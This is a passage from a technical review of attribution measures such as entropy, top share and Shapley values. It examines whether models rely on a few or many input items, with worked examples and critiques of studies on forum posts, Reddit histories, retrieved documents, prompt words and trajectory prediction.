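Entropy is a poor substitute for this test. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on models that classify documents, label their words or answer questions about them. Entropy and two other measures computed only from the scores ranked the explanations similarly, with correlations of 0.54 to 0.66. Effective complexity correlated very weakly with entropy and one of the other two, and not at all with the third. Low entropy therefore can't be taken as evidence that a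 few items are enough to reproduce the output. These results don't establish which measure is best, since effective complexity also depends on the ranking and on side effects of removal.

All these measures also depend on which score they summarise. For Muse Glimmer, Mohammadi lists eight pieces of the flight question individually: the two prices, the two travel times and the four other words with the largest Shapley values. Among these eight, the prices and times account for 19 per cent of the total absolute Shapley value but 49 per cent of the total absolute leave-one-out score. Removing a price from the complete question has a large effect, whereas the Shapley value also averages over versions of the question with so few words that a price means little.

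### What a normalised entropy of 0.90 can mean

Dividing entropy by ln n puts inputs of every length on a scale from 0 to 1. A value of 0.90 can occur even when one item scores far higher than the rest, so it doesn't establish that the model uses its items almost equally.

Suppose one item has share p and the other n − 1 items divide the remainder equally. The entropy is then

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + (1 − p) ln(n − 1).

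Setting H / ln n to 0.90 and solving for p gives:

| Items | Top share | Share of each other item | Top item compared with another | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68% | 32% | 2 times | 1.9 |
| 8 | 38% | 9% | 4 times | 6.5 |
| 30 | 26% | 2.5% | 10 times | 21 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 0.08% | about 200 times | 501 |

With 30 items, one post can have ten times the score of any other while the normalised entropy is still 0.90, because many small shares together contribute a lot of entropy. The effective number of items, 21, has the same problem, since it's calculated from the same entropy.

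The normalised entropy also rounds to 0.90 if 21 of the 30 posts have equal scores and the other nine score zero, but the top share is then only 5 per cent. Reporting the top share alongside the entropy distinguishes the two cases.

### What random scores would look like

Random scores are rarely equal, so a concentration measure needs a baseline for the unevenness that arises by chance. A convenient one assumes that the absolute scores are independent draws from the same exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones are rare. The expected entropy is then

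hₙ − 1, where hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

is the nth harmonic number. With two items, either item's share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average of −p ln p over that range is 1/4, so the two items together have an expected entropy of 1/2, which is h₂ − 1.

The same assumption gives an expected top share of hₙ / n and an expected Gini coefficient of (n − 1) / (2n). The next table compares these baselines with the inputs above, in which one item leads and the normalised entropy is 0.90:

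| Items | Normalised entropy: one leader | Random | Top share: one leader | Random | Gini: one leader | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 30 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.48 |

For 30 items, the input with one leading item looks *less* concentrated than random scores by both entropy and the Gini coefficient, because its other 29 equal scores outweigh the one large score. Only the top share shows the leading item, because fewer than 1 per cent of random sets of scores have a top share of 26 per cent or more. With eight items, a top share of 38 per cent is unremarkable, because about 28 per cent of random sets reach it.

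The baseline depends on the distribution assumed for the scores. If the scores are bell-shaped noise around zero, their absolute values are more even, and the expected normalised entropy for 30 items is about 0.92 instead of 0.88. So a difference of a few hundredths from either figure is weak evidence about the model.

A group of items chosen in advance needs a different baseline from a group chosen for its high scores. The two prices and two travel times in Mohammadi's flight question are four of its 49 pieces, so they would get 8.2 per cent of the credit if every piece got an equal share. For Muse Glimmer, they got 11.2 per cent. Mohammadi describes the 8.2 per cent as arithmetic, not as a threshold for significance. The four *largest* of 49 random exponential scores, however, have an expected share of 28 per cent, so comparing a top-4 share with 4/49 would make almost any set of scores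 look concentrated.

### When scores have opposite signs

Absolute values are necessary because signed scores can cancel. If one price raises the log-odds of choosing flight A and the other lowers them by the same amount, their scores sum to zero, as they would if neither price had any effect. Dividing by a signed total can also produce meaningless shares. With scores of 0.50 and −0.45, the total is 0.05, so the first item would have a share of 1,000 per cent.

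But absolute values can make the total much larger than the change in the output. Suppose three posts have scores of 0.30, −0.30 and 0.10. The output rises by only 0.10, while the absolute scores sum to 0.70. The first two posts have 43 per cent each, although together they have no net effect on the output. It therefore helps to report the ratio

|Σ φᵢ| / Σ |φᵢ|,

which is 0.14 here. It is 1 when all the scores have the same sign and 0 when they cancel completely. If the ratio is low, separate shares for the positive and negative scores are easier to interpret. Cancellation also affects effective complexity: with a tolerance of 0.10, it is zero for these three posts, because an empty history already gives an output close enough to the original.

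Adding up scores before calculating shares can hide the conflict. In one of Saifullah and colleagues' examples, a model classified a scanned document as a budget, and each word had separate scores for its text and its place in the layout. Integrated gradients gave some words a strong positive text score and a negative layout score. Adding each word's scores left some of these words with totals close to zero.

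Averaging can also have the opposite effect and make concentrated scores look diffuse. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of two explanations of one prediction, with scores of (−1, 0) and (0, 1). Each gives a nonzero score to only one feature, so its entropy is zero. Their average, (−0.5, 0.5), has the highest possible entropy for two features, ln 2.

To avoid this, Bhatt and colleagues developed ways of combining explanations that keep the entropy low. One method starts from each explanation and, one feature at a time, moves its scores towards the average, accepting a move only if it lowers the entropy. It also searches from the average towards each explanation, and keeps the result with the lowest entropy. This can make an explanation easier to read, but its low entropy isn't evidence that the model relies on a few features, because the method selects for low entropy.

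### When evidence is repeated

When several posts repeat one strong cue, the model's reliance can look spread out. Suppose one post raises a classifier's output by 0.60 and four others raise it by 0.05 each. If five more posts repeat the strong post's fact, and any one of the six is enough for the full 0.60, each of the six has a Shapley value of 0.10.

| | Fact in one post | Fact in six posts |
|---|---|---|
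| Top share | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| Effective number | 2.5 | 9.5 |

The classifier still gets most of its output from one fact, but by these measures it now appears to rely on nearly all ten posts. The Shapley values would be the same if the output rose by 0.60 only when all six posts were present.

Effective complexity separates these cases. Suppose the base value is 0.10, which makes the full output 0.90, and the tolerance is 0.25. If any copy is enough, keeping one gives 0.70, which is within the tolerance, so the effective complexity is one. If all six posts are needed, it is six. When the copies are known, one can also merge them into one item and report the shares before and after, which shows whether the model relies on few facts or on few posts.

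### When estimation noise spreads the credit

Taking absolute values stops positive and negative estimation errors from cancelling, so the errors add up in the total. Suppose only one of 30 posts matters and has a score of 0.50. The estimates for the other 29 should be zero, but each has a bell-shaped error with a standard error of 0.02. The average absolute error is then about 0.016, so the 29 posts add about 0.46 to the total. The important post's share falls from 100 to about 52 per cent.

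Using four times as many model calls halves the errors and raises the share to about 68 per cent. With 300 posts and the original error, the share would be only about 9 per cent. A longer input can therefore make a model seem to rely on more items simply because there are more noisy scores to add up.

This may partly explain why KernelSHAP ranked far below the other methods on average for complexity in Saifullah and colleagues' comparison. They used 200 coalitions, but in their timing tests one dataset had about 179 words per document, and each word had at least two scores. Estimating more than 350 scores from 200 outputs can produce large errors. Sparse regression, as in ContextCite, can bias the result the other way, because the weaker items it fails to detect get scores of exactly zero.

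Mohammadi reports an interval for each share by resampling the orders with replacement and recalculating the share. For the 11.2 per cent share, 1,000 resamples gave a 95 per cent interval from 9.8 to 12.4 per cent. The interval measures how much the share varies with the sample of orders, but resampling doesn't remove the upward bias in small absolute scores, because the resampled scores are noisy too.

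An analyst using permutation sampling can estimate the noise by splitting the orders into two halves, computing each item's score from each half, and taking half the difference between the two scores. The item's real effect cancels, leaving noise with the same standard error as the score from all the orders. The absolute values of these half-differences show how large the noise total is and how concentrated pure noise would look for that input. If their sum is close to the sum of the absolute scores, the shares give little information about the model.

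### Averaging over many inputs

Summaries across a dataset can also mislead when inputs differ in length. Random scores have an expected top share of 34 per cent for eight items but 13 per cent for 30. If one group of people writes fewer posts than another, the model may seem to rely more on single posts for that group, even if the scores are random for both.

The difference in length can even reverse a comparison. Suppose an analyst compares the average top shares for histories that a classifier flagged and histories that it didn't:

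| | 8 posts | 30 posts | Proportion with 8 posts | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.45 | 0.20 | 20% | 0.25 |
| Not flagged | 0.40 | 0.15 | 80% | 0.35 |

At each length, the flagged histories have the higher top share, but their overall average is lower because most of them are long. Normalising the entropy doesn't solve this, since its baseline also changes with length. Inputs with one item need to be counted separately, because their top share is always 1 and their normalised entropy is undefined (ln 1 is zero).

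Comparing similar inputs is safer. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, trained a network to predict how risky motorway situations feel to people from cues such as distance and relative speed. At each moment, they calculated the largest absolute Shapley value as a share of the total across cues. They then measured how this share changed as risk increased within each of 105 driving events. Length couldn't affect the comparison because the set of cues was fixed, and differences between events couldn't create the trend because each event was analysed separately.

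The share rose by a median of 0.011 per point of perceived risk. The trend was statistically clear (p < 0.001), but it would add only about 0.11 across the whole scale from 0 to 10. He and colleagues describe this as a modest increase, not near-exclusive reliance on one cue.

Another choice is whether to average the shares or to pool the scores first. Suppose the top item scores 0.40 in one input, where the absolute scores sum to 2.00, and 0.09 in another, where they sum to 0.10. The top shares are 20 and 90 per cent, which average 55 per cent. Pooling gives (0.40 + 0.09) / (2.00 + 0.10), or about 23 per cent. The average weights both inputs equally and measures how concentrated the scores are in a typical input. The pooled figure measures how much of the total attribution falls on top items, so inputs with large totals dominate it. A large gap between the two is a reason to check whether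 the high shares come from inputs whose scores are nearly all noise.

Pooling the items from all inputs into a single list measures something different from averaging the top share across inputs. If a classifier relies on exactly one post in each of 1,000 histories, and those posts all have equal scores, the average top share is 100 per cent, but the top post in the pooled list has a share of only 0.1 per cent.

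### A procedure for testing reliance on a few items

The following steps guard against most of these errors:

1. Fix the items, the removal method and the score before looking at the results. Merge known copies, or report the results both with and without merging.
2. For each input, calculate the top-1 share, a top-k share and the effective number. Record the absolute total and the ratio of the signed to the absolute total as well.
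3. Group the inputs by length, and report the number of inputs and the spread of results in each group.
4. Compare each input with a noise baseline for the same number of items, preferably one based on half-differences from its own sampled orders. Set aside inputs whose absolute total is no larger than the noise.
5. Run the model on only the top k items for several values of k, and compare the outputs with v(N) and with the outputs from random sets of k items.

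The last step is necessary because the same shares can have different causes:

| | Top k items alone nearly reproduce the output | Top k items alone don't |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k share well above noise | the few items are enough by themselves | the top items need lower-scoring ones, or opposing effects are missing |
| Top-k share near noise | repeated evidence is a likely cause | reliance may be diffuse, or many items may be needed together |

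The top share can be high and the test can still fail, even when the scores are exact. Suppose the output is 1 if post A is present with at least one of four other posts, and 0 otherwise. Post A has a Shapley value of 0.80 and the others have 0.05 each, so the top share is 80 per cent. Keeping only post A gives an output of 0, and adding any one of the others raises it to 1, so the model needs two posts.

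The test may also fail because the input is unusually short, so it helps to remove the top k items from the full history as well. In this example, deleting post A lowers the output from 1 to 0, which confirms that the model depends on post A, as the high score indicated, even though post A alone isn't enough.

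## What studies of posts, documents and other many-item inputs have found

For every user with more than one post or reply, Blum and colleagues calculated the normalised entropy of the SHAP scores that explain their forum classifier, EARLY-SIB. The mean was 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.13. From this they concluded that the classifier typically relies on a diverse set of signals rather than one dominant post or reply, and that the task requires the full range of a user's activity. The paper's other figures do not settle whether this conclusion is correct.

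### Short histories on a youth forum

At least a quarter of users on the forum had a single post or reply, half had three or fewer, and three quarters had eight or fewer. At least half of the users in the entropy average therefore had between two and eight items. For a user with three posts, the normalised entropy is 0.90 if one post has 56 per cent of the total and the other two have 22 per cent each.

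The figure gives some support to the conclusion. With the exponential baseline, random scores have an expected normalised entropy of 0.72 for two items, 0.76 for three and 0.83 for eight, so the classifier's scores are more even than random ones. But evenly spread scores don't show that the classifier needs all the posts, because scores also even out when posts repeat the same evidence.

The average also hides differences between users. Normalised entropy can't exceed 1, so a mean of 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.13 is possible only if some users have values of about 0.73 or lower. For a user with two posts, a value of 0.73 means that one post has about 80 per cent of the total. The dataset contains 284 users who later disclosed suidical thoughts or behaviour and 7,256 who didn't, so the mean mostly describes users who didn't. In histories with little evidence of risk, the shares may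 be mostly noise.

Another problem is that the classifier receives part of each post twice. One branch encodes every post and reply separately, and a second encodes a single string with the titles and tags of all the threads in which the user posted or replied. The second branch performed well on its own. When Blum and colleagues deleted the words "User posted" and "User replied to" from the string, balanced accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.69, a larger drop than when they left out the recurrent component.

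The paper and its appendix name the SHAP software but don't specify the estimator, how a post was removed, or whether its title was also removed from the string. The score covers both branches only if the title is removed too. If the title stays, the score leaves out the title's effect through the second branch, so a post whose title already contains the decisive evidence could score close to zero. The two choices give different value functions, and the entropy of 0.90 could come from either.

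Shortening the histories suggests that the evidence is more concentrated. Balanced accuracy was 0.65 when the classifier had only the latest post or reply, and it levelled off at around 0.72 with about 15. Guessing gives 0.50, so the latest item alone provides about two thirds of the improvement over chance. However, the accuracy with one item varied by 0.05 between test splits, and at least a quarter of users have only one item, so shortening their histories changes nothing.

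Blum and colleagues also looked at when users wrote their highest-scoring post or reply. Most users who later made a disclosure wrote it within the ten days before, and 23 per cent wrote it within the last day. They take this as a sign that early prediction is urgent. But a user who joins the forum and makes a disclosure a week later has written every post within ten days of it, so the timing of the top item is informative only when compared with the timing of the same user's other items.

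### Recent posts and full histories on Reddit

Longer histories allow a better test of whether old posts matter. *Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit* (Ahmed, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) followed 6,337 users from general-interest communities, such as those for books or cooking. Of these, 12.1 per cent later posted in a mental-health community. The models gave each user a risk score based only on what they had written before any such post.

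The study scores no individual posts. It trains models on different parts of the histories and compares their C-index, which is the probability that, of two users, the one who makes the transition sooner has the higher risk score. Guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for models that use word frequencies:

| Posts used | C-index |
|---|---|
| 10 latest | 0.677 |
| Earlier half of the history | 0.742 |
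| Later half of the history | 0.770 |
| All posts, combined | 0.763 |
| Both halves, kept separate | 0.772 |

Ahmed and colleagues found that performance was higher with the full history than with the 10 latest posts. They concluded that the signal is spread across a user's entire record, and that restricting a model to recent posts would waste useful information. But the model performs as well with the later half of the history as with all of it, and the last three figures differ by less than the variation between test splits (about 0.016).

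The earlier half is informative by itself but adds almost nothing to the later half, so the two are largely redundant. Removing the earlier half lowers the score by 0.002, and removing the later half lowers it by 0.030. If the halves are treated as two items with a base value of 0.5, their Shapley values are 0.122 and 0.150, which gives shares of 45 and 55 per cent and a normalised entropy of 0.99. By this measure the prediction relies on both halves almost equally, although the later half alone is enough.

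The 10 latest posts do much worse partly because they contain less text. The median user in this group had 36 posts, so half a history was usually more than ten posts. Another possible reason is that a longer text contains more different words, which lets the model infer how much a user has written. Halving each history preserves this cue, but limiting everyone to ten posts removes it. The amount a user has written is a strong predictor. A model with no text, which used measures such as the number of posts and the variety of communities, reached a C-index of 0.797. In a more flexible version with a C-index of 0.941, shuffling the number of posts between users lowered the index by 0.35.

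The number of posts is also a questionable predictor here because it grows with the time between a user's first post and the end of observation, which is the time the C-index ranks. Ahmed and colleagues excluded the number of days since a user's last post from their main results because of a similar problem, but they kept the number of posts. Some of the apparent value of old posts may therefore come from the length of the observation period rather than from what the user wrote.

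The number of posts also complicates their evidence about order. A recurrent network that read up to 100 posts in sequence scored 0.790, compared with 0.758 for a model that averaged the posts' vectors. They attribute the gain to the order of the posts, but the recurrent network can also detect how many posts there are, which averaging hides. Shuffling the posts before training would distinguish between the two explanations.

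Recency mattered more for identifying which users would make the transition. Ahmed and colleagues multiplied each post's word frequencies by exp(−λd/365), where d is the post's age in days, so with λ = 1 a year-old post counts 37 per cent as much as a new one. This hardly changed the C-index, which peaked at 0.769. But the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well a model identifies those users, rose from 0.244 to 0.326. A random ranking would score about 0.12.

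All these figures come from training a new model on each selection of posts, so they measure how much usable information the posts contain, not how much a given model depends on them. A model trained on full histories may rely heavily on old posts even if a model trained without them would perform about as well.

### Deleting the posts that a profiler cites

Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *GraphProfiler*, did test individual posts. Their system uses GPT-4o, a language model, to infer attributes such as age, sex or income from a person's posts. The aim is to identify the few posts that someone would have to rewrite to protect their privacy. It works in four steps:

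1. The language model extracts entities and relationships from each post, and the system stores them in a graph with a link to the post.
2. For each attribute, the system retrieves the parts of the graph that seem relevant.
3. The language model infers the attribute and cites the graph records that support its answer.
4. The system follows the links from those records back to the posts.

Each post is scored as either cited or not cited. In real Reddit histories from 208 users, the median share of posts cited was 2.6 per cent for age and 3.1 per cent for sex. Khan and colleagues concluded that inferences like these often depend on a small subset of a person's posts.

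The percentages alone are weak evidence for this. The language model can cite only what the system retrieves, so in a long history the cited share will be small even if the evidence is spread widely. The histories averaged 450 comments, and 3 per cent of 450 is still 13 or 14 comments.

Their removal and keep-only tests are more informative. For the removal test, they chose 30 users in each dataset whose attributes the system had inferred correctly, deleted posts, rebuilt the graph and repeated the inference. For the keep-only test, they gave the language model a few posts and no graph. The table shows how often the inference was correct:

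| Posts available | Real Reddit histories | Synthetic histories |
|---|---|---|
| All except the cited posts | 73.3% | 66.4% |
| All except as many random posts | 88.3% | 80.9% |
| Only the cited posts | 51.9% | 58.2% |
| Only as many random posts | 7.5% | 4.9% |

The cited posts alone are enough to recover the attribute about half the time, far more often than random posts, but most inferences remain correct without them. Repeated evidence produces this pattern, so Khan and colleagues warn that protecting a long history may require several rounds of checking and rewriting. In the synthetic histories, deleting the cited posts had a large effect on inferences about location, place of birth, income and sex, and a smaller effect on those about education and relationship status.

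Success also fell after random deletions, from 100 to 88.3 per cent on Reddit, although these removed only a small part of each history. Every inference in the test started out correct, so any change between runs could only lower the figure. The effect specific to the cited posts is therefore the gap between the first two rows, about 15 percentage points in both datasets. On Reddit, this is a difference of nine inferences, with 44 correct out of 60 in one row and 53 in the other.

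Deleting the cited posts reduced the similarity between the old and new Reddit histories by 2.8 points on a measure of overall meaning, while deleting the same number of random posts reduced it by 0.2. The random posts were not necessarily the same length as the cited ones. The cited posts probably contained more text, or more distinctive text, which may explain some of their larger effect.

Khan and colleagues also asked two people to judge whether sets of posts supported the inferred attribute, without telling them which sets the system had cited and which were random. They judged the cited posts supportive in 85 per cent of cases and the random posts in 33 per cent. This is evidence of corroborative attribution, but only the removal test measures what the inference depended on.

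### Retrieved documents that the generator ignores

When a language model answers from retrieved documents, attribution scores are often concentrated on a few of them. Randl and colleagues gave three language models ten short documents per question, averaging about 50 to 90 words, and estimated each document's Shapley value. They then calculated each document's share of the positive scores. Most shares clustered around 5 per cent, half the 10 per cent that an equal split would give, while a few documents had much larger shares. Randl and colleagues describe this as near-binary use of the documents.

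The important documents were often not the ones that the retriever, the model that searches for documents, had ranked highest. The next table shows how often the retriever's first choice was outside the language model's top three. Each cell gives the figures for two retrievers, DRAGON and Arctic Embed 2:

| Question set | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts about people, places and works) | 77.5%, 76.5% | 72.0%, 74.5% | 40.5%, 41.5% |
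| TREC CAsT (questions from conversations) | 40.0%, 34.0% | 32.0%, 35.0% | 47.0%, 45.0% |
| QAMPARI (questions with several answers) | 23.0%, 28.0% | 16.0%, 21.0% | 41.0%, 38.0% |

With ten documents, the figure would be 70 per cent if the two rankings were unrelated. On PopQA, the retriever's first choice therefore did no better than a random document for Llama and Qwen. On the other two question sets, the rankings agreed more often than they would by chance for every model.

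Disagreement doesn't always mean that the language model chose badly. Randl and colleagues also scored the words that drove the retrievers' choices and found that nouns and names dominated, which they compare to keyword matching. A document can share the question's names without containing the answer, and ignoring it would then be correct. Disagreement can also arise when no document matters much, because the model can answer without them and small differences decide the ranking. That explanation doesn't fit PopQA well, since Gemma, the largest of the three models and probably the one with the most knowledge stored in its weights, agreed with the retrievers most often.

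To measure agreement, Randl and colleagues count a document as used if its share is more than 1.5 times an equal share. Their measure, WARG, is

(mean retriever score of used documents − mean retriever score of the others) / (largest value this difference could have).

Suppose four documents have retriever scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the language model uses the first and third. The scores of the used documents average 3 and those of the others average 2, a difference of 1. If the model had used the first two, the difference would have been 3.5 − 1.5 = 2, so WARG is 0.5. Correct answers tended to have high WARG scores on both datasets tested, PopQA and QAMPARI.

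Position doesn't seem to explain the concentration. When Randl and colleagues mixed five retrieved documents with five random ones, the retrieved documents scored higher whether they came first or last. When they shuffled ten retrieved documents, they found little systematic bias towards early positions. These contexts were short, and position may matter more in long ones.

The evidence for near-binary use comes from the scores themselves, so some useful documents may fall in the cluster near 5 per cent only because other documents repeat their content.

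### Prompt words that carry little meaning

Credit is much more spread out when the items are single words. Mohammadi divided the credit for a language model's choice between two flights among 49 pieces of the prompt. Across sixteen versions of the question, the two prices and two travel times together received a median of 8.6 per cent of the credit for Muse Glimmer, close to the 8.2 per cent they would get from an equal split. Gemma 4 31B had the highest median of the four models, at 37.7 per cent. In every model, most of the credit went to the labels, connecting words, instructions and line breaks.

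In one version, the piece with the highest score for Muse Glimmer's answer was the letter "B" in the instruction "Answer with a single letter, A or B." The output is the log-odds of answering A instead of B, and a model is probably less likely to answer B if the instruction doesn't offer it. The letter can therefore get a high score by making B an available answer, without affecting which flight the model favours. The score is correct for this value function, but it doesn't measure how the model weighs the flights.

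In a second analysis, every prompt is a complete question, so the results don't depend on how the models react to a prompt full of gaps. The items are ten harmless edits, such as replacing "Flight" with "Option" or a comma with a semicolon, and one real change that switches the price of the first flight between $200 and $350. Running all 2,048 combinations gives exact Shapley values. Mohammadi repeated this for hotels and smartphones, and found that edits to wording and formatting could have effects as large as the price change. This is better evidence than the first analysis that the models respond to presentation.

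Effects also changed with the surrounding wording. Adding "only" to "costs $200" should make the cheaper flight more attractive, and it did in the original question. Mohammadi then added "only" to all 1,024 versions of the question that the ten harmless edits can produce. For Muse Glimmer, the word raised the probability of the cheaper flight in 347 versions, lowered it in 429 and left it unchanged in 248. A score from one prompt may therefore not apply when the same question is worded differently.

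Some text had a large effect but received little credit. Adding one sentence that describes the respondent as a consumer lowered the probability that Gemma 4 12B would choose the cheaper flight from 0.915 to about one half, a fall of roughly 2.4 in log-odds, but the sentence received only about 1 per cent of the credit. Mohammadi interprets the sentence as changing how the model responds to the flights. Such an effect appears only when most of the question is present, so the Shapley value understates it.

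### Neighbours in traffic and in basketball

An earlier study, *You Mostly Walk Alone* (Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021), found a case in which nearly all the credit went to one item. It examined models that predict where a pedestrian, vehicle or player will move next. These models take as input the target's own past path and the paths of its neighbours, and the developers of several of them had said that reasoning about interactions partly explained the models' accuracy.

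Makansi and colleagues computed Shapley values for each model's prediction error, so an item gets a positive score if it makes the prediction more accurate. To remove a neighbour, they cut its connection to the target inside the model. To remove the target's own past, they replaced it with a path in which the target stands still. Neighbours differ from scene to scene, so they took the highest neighbour score in each scene and averaged these scores over the dataset.

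On three standard datasets, the average maximum was close to zero, and almost the same as the score of an unrelated agent inserted into the scene. The target's own past received nearly all the credit. On recordings of basketball games, neighbours mattered much more, although the target's past still had the largest score. Removing all neighbours at once gave the same picture. These are the average distances between the true path and the best of several predicted paths, for a model called Trajectron++:

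| Dataset | With neighbours | Without neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| ETH-UCY (pedestrians) | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Stanford Drone Dataset (a university campus) | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| nuScenes (city driving) | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| SportVU (basketball) | 4.86 | 6.62 |

Removing all the neighbours together is the decisive test, because it rules out redundancy between them.

Taking the maximum biases the summary upwards. If the scores of ten neighbours were pure noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest would average about 0.15. This bias makes the near-zero results more convincing, since even the most influential neighbour contributed almost nothing. It weakens the basketball comparison, in which the highest of many real scores is compared with the score of one inserted agent, although the joint removal confirms that neighbours matter there. The maximum also can't show whether a model relies on one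 neighbour or several. In one basketball scene, three players and the ball all contributed substantially, while in another nearly all of the contribution came from the target's past.

The measurement doesn't quite support the conclusion that the models don't use interactions on the standard datasets. A neighbour that changes the prediction but makes it better as often as worse would have an average score near zero. One model, Social-STGCNN, did use its neighbours a little. Removing them left its distance errors unchanged but worsened its negative log-likelihood, which measures how well the whole predicted distribution fits, from −1.05 to −0.95.

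### Concentrated, diffuse or undecided

These results don't support a general rule that models rely on a few items or on many. The number depends on the type of item, the amount of repeated evidence and the task. The table classifies each finding and lists a further test that would strengthen it or settle the question.

| Study | Items | Reliance | Useful further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blum and colleagues | posts and replies | cannot tell | run the classifier on the top post alone, with only that post's title in the string |
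| Ahmed and colleagues | parts of a posting history | cannot tell; the information is repeated over time | compare the 10 latest posts with 10 random ones |
| Khan and colleagues | posts | concentrated in about half of cases, with other posts able to replace the cited ones | repeat the inference with nothing deleted, and match random posts by length |
| Randl and colleagues | retrieved documents | concentrated, judging by the scores | answer again from the highest-scoring documents alone |
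| Mohammadi | words of a prompt | diffuse | score the difference between two complete questions that differ only in price |
| Makansi and colleagues, standard datasets | own path and neighbours | concentrated on the target's own path | score changes in the prediction as well as in its error |
| Makansi and colleagues, basketball | own path, players and ball | more diffuse, but different in each scene | remove the top neighbour, then the top two, and so on |

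## What high and low scores do not show about the model

A near-zero score for a retrieved document can mean that the document is irrelevant or that the model already knows what it contains. Suppose a language model gives the correct answer with these probabilities:

| | No document | With the document | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model knows the fact, and the document states it | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
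| The model doesn't know the fact, and the document is about something else | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

With a single document, the leave-one-out score, the Shapley value and the Banzhaf value are all 0.02 in both rows. Only the output without the document, v(∅), distinguishes the two cases.

A high score also doesn't always mean that the item contained the answer. Suppose someone asks which city hosted a fair, and the only document in the input says that the fair was the Exposition Universelle of 1889. The document gets a high score because the model needs it to identify the fair, but the answer, "Paris", comes from the model's in-weight knowledge.

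### Adding the knowledge by fine-tuning

In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) compared attribution scores before and after a model learned relevant facts. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B on a collection of cybersecurity texts. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions asked without context from 42.2 to 76.6 per cent for Llama and from 53.8 to 96.8 per cent for Qwen3 8B.

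The test used 1,987 questions, each with six passages. Three came from the fine-tuning texts and three from related texts that the models hadn't seen in fine-tuning. A search system found passages that matched the question and its correct answer, and GPT-4o picked the most relevant ones. GPT-4o then rewrote the six passages, in shuffled order, as one coherent document with a marker at the start of each passage.

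Trinh and colleagues scored the passages with ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley. TokenShapley compares the model's internal states for the response tokens with those for the context tokens, rather than removing text.

Two of their measures use the accuracy of the base model, before fine-tuning:

utility = (accuracy with only the top k passages − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with all − accuracy with none)

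removal impact = (accuracy with all − accuracy without the top k) / (accuracy with all − accuracy with none)

Utility measures whether the top passages are sufficient, and removal impact measures whether they are necessary. Suppose accuracy is 50 per cent with no passages, 80 per cent with all six, 74 per cent with only the top three and 71 per cent with only the other three. The utility is (74 − 50)/(80 − 50) = 0.80, and the removal impact is (80 − 71)/(80 − 50) = 0.30.

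The third measure compares the ranking of passages for the base model with the ranking for the fine-tuned model:

consistency = Σ 0.5ᵈ · (number of passages in both top-d lists) / d.

Half of the weight falls on whether the two rankings have the same passage in first place. Two unrelated rankings of six passages would score about 0.33 on average. These are the results, with utility and impact for the top three passages:

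| Method | Utility, Qwen3 32B | Removal impact, Qwen3 32B | Consistency, Llama 3 8B | Consistency, Qwen3 8B | Consistency, Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| AttriBoT | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

TracLLM's top three passages recover the whole gain from the context, but removing them loses less than half of it, so the other three passages must supply much of the same evidence. The Llama figures for utility and impact are less certain. All 18 figures for ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM are multiples of one eighth, as they would be if the full context had added only eight correct answers. One question would then change a figure by 0.125.

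On the two smaller models, the consistency of AttriBoT and TracLLM is barely above the 0.33 expected by chance. Trinh and colleagues argue that a faithful method should rank a passage the same whether or not the model already knows its content. That standard is questionable for scores based on removal, because if the fine-tuned model no longer needs a passage, removing it has little effect and its score should be low. Low consistency shows that the scores depend on the model's knowledge as well as on the passage, but it does not show that the methods estimated the scores badly. Fine-tuning on unrelated text would show how much the rankings change without any relevant new knowledge.

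Trinh and colleagues also tried to use the scores to identify each passage's source, labelling high-scoring passages as in-context evidence and the rest as in-weight knowledge. They tested these rules on questions that the model could answer without context only after fine-tuning. The best result was 52 per cent correct, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Changing the threshold would not have helped much on the two smaller models, because the scores barely differed between the two kinds of passage.

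The labels record where a passage came from, which may differ from what the model used. One of the paper's definitions draws both the questions and their answers from the training set. If fine-tuning included those answers, the model wouldn't need any of the six passages, and the passages would differ little in how much the model depended on them. GPT-4o's rewriting may also have moved information between passages, and its linking phrases may not make sense once a passage is removed.

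Scores can have this limitation and still pass removal tests. On five other datasets, ContextCite had the highest linear datamodeling score for every model, between 0.77 and 0.97. It predicted the effects of removal well, but removal tests can't show whether a low-scoring passage was irrelevant or already known to the model. In the paper, a combined measure of utility, impact and consistency ranks the methods differently from removal tests. But the combined measure uses the cybersecurity questions and the removal tests use other datasets, so the data may explain some of the difference.

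### Asking the model where its answer came from

Another approach is to ask the model whether it used the document or its own knowledge. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, studied how four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters answer this question. They started with 155 simple facts that the models might know and gave each model a one-sentence document. The instructions told the model to use a relevant document even if it contradicted what the model knew. The expected results for the capital of France were:

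| Document | Answer | Reported source |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | context |
| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | context |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | knowledge |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | knowledge |

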